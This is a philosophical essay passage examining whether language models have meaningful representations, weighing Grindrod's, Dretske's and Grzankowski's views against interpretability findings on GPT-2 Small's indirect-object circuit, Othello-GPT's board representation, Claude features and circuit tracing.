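Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, names Grzankowski as one of the philosophers who approach the question through theories of mental content, and argues for a different approach. Grindrod thinks learning to predict words does not give a model any function that involves the world, since a model could become very good at continuing texts in an artificial language whose expressions referred to nothing. He also finds it odd that fine-tuning should determine whether a model has contentful states, when it contributes relatively little to the models' impressive performance.

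This last argument is weak because the part of training that makes a model fluent need not be the part that gives its states meaning. Fine-tuning also plays a larger role than it used to, since developers now use reinforcement learning extensively to improve models' reasoning and programming.

Grindrod's positive proposal is that a model's words can be meaningful even if the model has no contentful mental states, because the words belong to a language that already exists. He draws on Gareth Evans's distinction between producers of a naming practice, who can interact with the thing named and add information about it, and consumers, who rely on the information that others supply. Language models are consumers of every name they use, as everyone alive today is of the name "Aristotle". Grindrod also appeals to Ruth Millikan, who holds that words have meaning because of the functions that explain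 why people keep reproducing them. A language model has learned from the history of words' use, whereas an ant that happens to trace a sentence in the sand is not reproducing words for any such reason.

If Grindrod is right, "Aristotle" in ChatGPT's output refers to Aristotle. Grzankowski can accept this, because he asks whether meaning guides what happens inside the model, and a word can have a public meaning even if meaning plays no such role. Grindrod sets aside whether models are intelligent or perform speech acts such as asserting, so he does not show that a model can lie. His argument does show that a model's sentences could be meaningful even if it had no meaningful thoughts.

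### If Dretske is wrong

Goldstein and Levinstein do not rely on a single theory of representation. They collect five conditions from several of them and argue that language models meet each one:

| Condition | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Information | Internal states carry information about the world |
| Causal power | Those states affect what the system does |
| Reasoning | They affect it in ways that resemble ordinary reasoning |
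| Structure | Relations among the states mirror relations among the things they represent |
| Selection | A process like evolution or learning produced the states |

Dretske's account combines information, causal power and selection. The structural condition gives partly independent support for the same conclusion. Goldstein and Levinstein describe an experiment in which researchers showed GPT-3, a model trained only on text, how some names for shades of red correspond to the numerical codes computers use for colours. The model could then work out codes for shades of blue. This suggests that relations among its colour concepts mirror relations among the colours. Structure alone cannot settle what a state represents, because different sets of things can stand in the same relations, but it can support the other evidence.

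So to refute Grzankowski's claim that models could have representations, a critic who rejects Dretske's theory would also have to reject the other theories or show that models don't meet their conditions. Some philosophers reject them all because they think meaning is a basic feature of the world or depends on conscious experience. Goldstein and Levinstein mostly leave such views aside because it is hard to say whether an AI system could have the properties these views require.

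They also concede that the conditions come in degrees and that even a Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner, may partly meet some of them. They think the case for language models is much stronger, but find the evidence inconclusive on whether models have the stable dispositions to act that beliefs and desires require. A model could therefore have representations in Grzankowski's sense without having much of a mind.

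## What have researchers found inside models, and does it meet his test?

Grzankowski relies on two early studies of small models. One examined GPT-2 Small, which has about 117 million parameters, and the other examined an even smaller model that predicts moves in the board game Othello. He offers them as a proof of concept and sees no reason in principle why the methods should not work on larger models. He thinks researchers found a "dumb process" in GPT-2 Small and a real spark of intelligence in the Othello model.

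### How GPT-2 Small decides who got the milk

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, studied how GPT-2 Small completes sentences in which one of two people gives something to the other. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary", the indirect object. Over 100,000 sentences of this kind, the model gave the right name a higher probability than the wrong one 99.3% of the time. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports only 79.7% in a new run, which may reflect different sentences or stricter scoring. Wang and colleagues measured how strongly the model preferred the right name with the logit difference:

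logit difference = ln [P(Mary) / P(John)]

The average was 3.56, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1.

GPT-2 Small has 144 attention heads, components that move information from one token to another. To find the ones that mattered, the researchers replaced a head's output with what it would have been for a sentence containing three unrelated names. If the preference for "Mary" fell sharply, the head had been carrying information that the task required. They started from the heads that directly affect the answer and worked backwards, and concluded that the model carries out three steps:

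1. Identify all the names so far (Mary, John, John).
2. Remove every name that occurs more than once (John).
3. Output the remaining name (Mary).

Their circuit contains 26 heads in seven classes. Duplicate token heads detect that "John" has occurred before. S-inhibition heads, where S stands for "subject", use this signal to reduce the attention that name mover heads give to "John", and the name mover heads copy the name they still attend to. Previous token heads and induction heads provide another way to detect the repetition. Negative name movers lower the score of the correct answer, and backup name movers copy the name if the usual name movers stop working. When the researchers replaced the outputs of all the other heads with averages that carried no information about the names, the circuit kept 87% of the logit difference.

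Grzankowski thinks this is mechanical pattern matching. Someone who understood the sentence might use its grammar, or the fact that John is giving and people don't usually give things to themselves, but the circuit seems to use neither. Its duplicate token heads also respond to repeated tokens in meaningless random strings.

But GPT-2 Small might still pass Dretske's test for representation. The duplicate signal indicates that a word has occurred before, and training may well have recruited it for that reason. Grzankowski allows that the model may have original intentionality, or even intelligence, at identifying repeated words. He calls the process dumb because these are the wrong representations for a competent user of the verb "to give". His verdict therefore depends on a view of what competence involves as well as on Dretske's test.

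### When both names appear twice

In the sentence "After John and Mary went to the shops, Mary was tired, and John gave a bottle of milk to", step 1 finds John, Mary, Mary and John. Step 2 removes both names, so step 3 has nothing left to output, though a competent speaker would still say "Mary".

When Wang and colleagues tried sentences like this, GPT-2 Small preferred the wrong name in 23.4% of cases, compared with 0.7% for ordinary sentences. When the extra sentence repeated the giver's name instead, the figure was 0.4%, so the added words alone did not cause the errors. This supports the claim that the model relies on repetition, but the three steps don't explain why it still got most of the sentences right.

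Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, investigated this with 200 prompts of each type. They found these logit differences:

| Times the recipient is named | Full model | Original circuit alone | Extended circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Once | 3.484 | 3.119 | – |
| Twice | 2.118 | 2.722 | 1.621 |
| Three times | 1.227 | 3.174 | 0.974 |

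The researchers say that the model favours the right name about 89% of the time when the recipient appears twice. The 89% is an average score of 2.118 converted to a probability, so it is better read as odds of roughly 8 to 1 than as the share of answers that were correct.

The original circuit does better than the full model on sentences it should be unable to solve. Nainani and colleagues traced this to the knockout procedure, which had cut the connections that would have carried information about the repetition of "Mary" but kept those for "John". The circuit therefore suppressed "John" every time, which happened to be correct. The full model uses the same 26 heads, but with additional connections that also carry the information about "Mary".

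Researchers only partly understand how GPT-2 Small chooses between two repeated names. The model does better when the recipient's name comes first in the sentence, and one early head mostly attends to whichever name came first. It should therefore do worse when the sentence begins "After John and Mary" than when it begins "After Mary and John", although the order doesn't affect who received the milk.

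The evidence still supports Grzankowski's verdict, but less firmly than he states it. The three steps don't fully describe how the model does the task, and what Nainani and colleagues added looks no more like linguistic competence. However, two S-inhibition heads attend mostly to the second "John" even in the full model, which could be because of its position or because it is the subject of "gave". Wang and colleagues also left the network's other main components, its multilayer perceptrons, largely unexamined, although the model cannot do the task without them.

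Research on larger models has not settled whether they understand or only match patterns. *Transformers converge to invariant algorithmic cores* (2026) reports that editing a compact part of the activations reversed the answer in six models, including Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2. But the sentences in each pair differed in which name was repeated as the giver. Changing that name changes both the repeated word and who gives the drink, so the result fits pattern matching and understanding equally well.

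### The board inside Othello-GPT

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an eight-by-eight board. A move is legal only if it traps some of the opponent's discs in a line between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. You can't tell which moves are legal without knowing who holds which squares.

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a model on 20 million Othello games made up of random legal moves. It saw each game only as a list of squares, such as "E3", and never saw the board or the rules. After training, its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before. The researchers also trained a model without any games that began with C5, one of the four possible opening moves. Its predictions were still illegal just 0.02% of the time, so it had not just memorised games.

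They then trained probes to tell from the model's activations whether each square was empty, black or white. The best probe was wrong about 1.7% of squares. *Agentic Large Language Models* raises the worry that this non-linear probe might have computed the board itself rather than reading it from the activations. A comparison partly answers this, because the same kind of probe was wrong about a quarter of the time on an untrained network.

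An intervention gives better evidence. Li and colleagues altered the activations until the probe's output for one disc changed to the other colour, and then let the model continue. Its predictions averaged 0.12 errors against the legal moves on the edited board, compared with 2.68 without the intervention. The method also worked for boards that no legal game could reach, with 0.06 errors instead of 2.59.

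Linear probes, which only weight and add up activations, had performed badly at telling black from white. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) found that this was because the model codes discs as "mine" or "yours", relative to the player about to move. A linear probe trained on those labels was up to 99.6% accurate. The researchers could then flip a disc in the model's representation of the board by adding a vector at each layer, with an average of 0.10 errors. Grzankowski mentions this in a footnote as progress on working out exactly what a state represents.

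The model's board representation does not explain everything the model does. From about the middle of the game, the model often works out the legal moves at an earlier layer than the complete board, perhaps because simpler cues are enough once few squares are empty. Editing the board representation still worked late in the game, with 0.112 errors, so the model seems to use a shortcut as well as the board representation.

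Later work has mostly supported the basic finding. *MetaOthello* (2026) says that it holds across architectures and training setups, citing Yuan and Søgaard's *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025), which tested several language models. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) describes the 25-million-parameter model as updating its board and then using it to predict moves. A 2024 LessWrong post cited by *From States to Dynamics* (2026) has a less flattering title, "OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics". Working out the board from many rules of thumb would make the model less impressive, but Dretske's account doesn't require an elegant method.

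### What the interventions leave open

The probes show that a state indicates what is on a square, and the interventions show that the state affects the model's predictions. Dretske also requires that the system recruited the state *because* of what it indicates, which neither experiment tests directly.

There is still good reason to believe that the Othello model represents the board. The model improved by predicting legal moves, and which moves are legal depends on the board. The colour of one disc also affects many different moves, depending on the discs around it, so the internal state for that colour is not just a signal that one particular move is likely. The model's success with impossible boards supports this too, since it cannot have learned the right moves for those boards from examples.

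More direct evidence would have to come from training. Researchers could save copies of a model as it learns and check whether it comes to rely on a state as that state becomes more accurate. They could also train a second model on a game in which colour doesn't affect which moves are legal, and see whether it still represents colour.

Another question is what the board is. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026), which applies a theory of understanding to Othello-GPT, notes that a convention connects each move token to a square. The model has no contact with a physical board, and Grzankowski suggests that it may represent an abstract one. He doubts that we would call it an intelligent Othello player, but he thinks its use of the board is a real spark of intelligence if Li and colleagues are correct.

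### Larger language models

*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) collects evidence against the view that language models only match surface statistics. Much of this evidence concerns features, which are directions in a model's activations that correspond to something in the input. A model can store more features than it has neurons if the features overlap. To separate them, researchers train a second network called a sparse autoencoder.

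Anthropic's researchers found a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet for the Golden Gate Bridge. It responds to pictures and to descriptions in several languages, and it activates most strongly only when the bridge is present. When the researchers fixed it at ten times its normal maximum, the model described itself as the bridge. These findings are evidence that the feature indicates the bridge and can affect the output, although such an extreme setting is weaker evidence of what the feature does at ordinary strength.

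Beckmann and Queloz add that a model learns to distinguish two things only if doing so helps it predict text. This is a general reason to think that training recruits features because of what they indicate. Titus's worry about word patterns remains, but it is harder to defend for a feature that responds to photographs as well as words.

Beckmann and Queloz distinguish three kinds of understanding: having concepts, connecting them into facts about the world, and grasping a principle that unifies many facts. Some networks seem to acquire a principle suddenly. They memorise their training examples for a long time and then start to solve new ones, usually while becoming simpler inside. But Beckmann and Queloz also find memorised passages, word-sequence statistics and shallow rules of thumb in language models. They recommend asking which mechanism handles a given task, because they think a single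 crude circuit or good representation doesn't show how intelligent the whole model is.

Circuit tracing follows features through a computation. In 2025, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model in commercial use. As Friedman and Duede (2026) explain in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, the method replaces parts of the model with components that imitate them using far fewer active features. Researchers can then see which features lead to which others. When the model writes a rhyming couplet, for example, features for possible final words can shape the words that come before them in the line.

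This is closer to what Grzankowski wants than the GPT-2 circuit is, because a representation of a later word guides the words before it. However, a traced circuit describes the replacement model, so it explains the original only as far as the two work alike.

### How much can the tools show?

Redundancy had already complicated the GPT-2 study. When Wang and colleagues knocked out all the name movers, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because backup heads took over. They also found sets of heads whose removal affected the circuit and the full model very differently, with a gap of up to 87% of the original logit difference, so the circuit was incomplete. Sparse autoencoders have other problems, since they can split one feature into several or pick up statistical accidents.

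He, Wu and colleagues (*Same behavior, different mechanism*, 2026) ask which claims about a mechanism a finite number of experiments can establish. They prove that no amount of data will support a claim if the experiment cannot distinguish the actual mechanism from one that would make the claim false. Researchers can sometimes solve this by changing what they record or intervene on. The team certified 220 of 223 claims about circuits in seven models with up to 7.6 billion parameters.

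Their results support Grzankowski's basic point about behaviour. Six models with the GPT-2 Small architecture were 98.9% to 99.8% accurate on the indirect-object task, but they did not all need the same number of heads to carry the answer. Using two heads instead of three does not make a model more or less intelligent. A certificate can establish that certain heads carry a name, but someone still has to judge whether carrying it that way amounts to understanding.

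### Does interpretability need behaviour?

Friedman and Duede argue that researchers who search inside models for beliefs, desires and intentions are looking in the wrong place, though they don't cite Grzankowski. These researchers typically list what a belief must do and then look for a state that does it. On one list, beliefs must be mostly true, fit together, occur across different subjects and guide behaviour.

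Friedman and Duede point out that a probe that can sort a model's activations for true sentences from those for false ones might have picked up something that usually goes with truth, such as being widely believed by experts. They see a similar problem in Othello-GPT, where the labels "black" and "white" gave very different results from "mine" and "yours".

Their main objection is that probes cannot tell belief from acceptance. To accept something is to treat it as a good enough basis for action, whether or not you believe it. A defence lawyer might accept that her client is innocent while preparing the case, but doubt it at home. What she accepts guides her work and fits with her other assumptions, so it could pass much the same tests as a belief. We could tell the two apart by changing the situation, because beliefs respond to evidence and stay fairly stable across contexts, whereas acceptance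 varies with the practical stakes. Current probes are too coarse to detect this difference.

Friedman and Duede say the same about intentions. A model that has settled on "hat" as its rhyme may write a line that would also suit "cat". This need not mean that it was never committed to "hat", since people often keep a second plan open while carrying out the first. They think we need to see how a system acts in many situations before we can say what such a state is.

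They draw on a 2017 paper in which John Krakauer and colleagues argued that neuroscience had focused too much on circuits and too little on behaviour. Nobody could discover flight by studying an ostrich feather in isolation. In a more detailed example, weakly electric fish alter their electric fields to avoid interfering with one another. Researchers mapped this response by applying signals to the whole fish. They realised only by watching the fish hunt that broad signals are mostly communication, while prey produce narrow ones. When they applied narrow signals, they found a filtering mechanism they would otherwise have missed.

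Friedman and Duede therefore want researchers to start by varying models' training, prompts, tools and earlier conversation and observing how the models behave. In one study they cite, researchers asked models whether single-use plastics should be banned and then watched which utensils they chose. After the models read about or debated such questions, both their stated views and their choices shifted. Friedman and Duede still see a place for interpretability, but they don't expect it to provide the largest part of the explanation.

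The objection about acceptance is a good one against probes used alone. But behaviour in a single setting has the same problem, because in court the lawyer acts just as she would if she believed her client. Changing the stakes or evidence separates belief from acceptance, and researchers can record and edit activations while they make that change. The objection also doesn't affect the case for a spark of intelligence in Othello-GPT, since Grzankowski needs the board state to be a representation, not a belief. It matters more for his remarks about lying, because a liar has to believe that what she says is false.

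Grzankowski can also accept much of what Krakauer and colleagues say. He says that he starts with a hypothesis about what competence consists in and then looks inside the model for evidence of it. For the indirect-object task, he leaves the details to linguistics. Linguists develop their theories largely from what speakers say and which sentences speakers find acceptable, so evidence from behaviour helps him decide what to look for.

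The weak point in this reply is that the verdict is unreliable if the hypothesis is wrong. Competent speakers might also use shortcuts, like the speaker with a "Chomsky module" in Cappelen and Dever's example, who checks her shortcuts against the rules of grammar. If people sometimes finish a sentence by picking the name they have heard only once, finding this shortcut in GPT-2 Small would not show that it lacks competence. Better evidence of a lack of competence is that the model often gives the wrong name a higher probability when both names appear twice, which suggests that nothing in it reliably corrects the shortcut when it fails.
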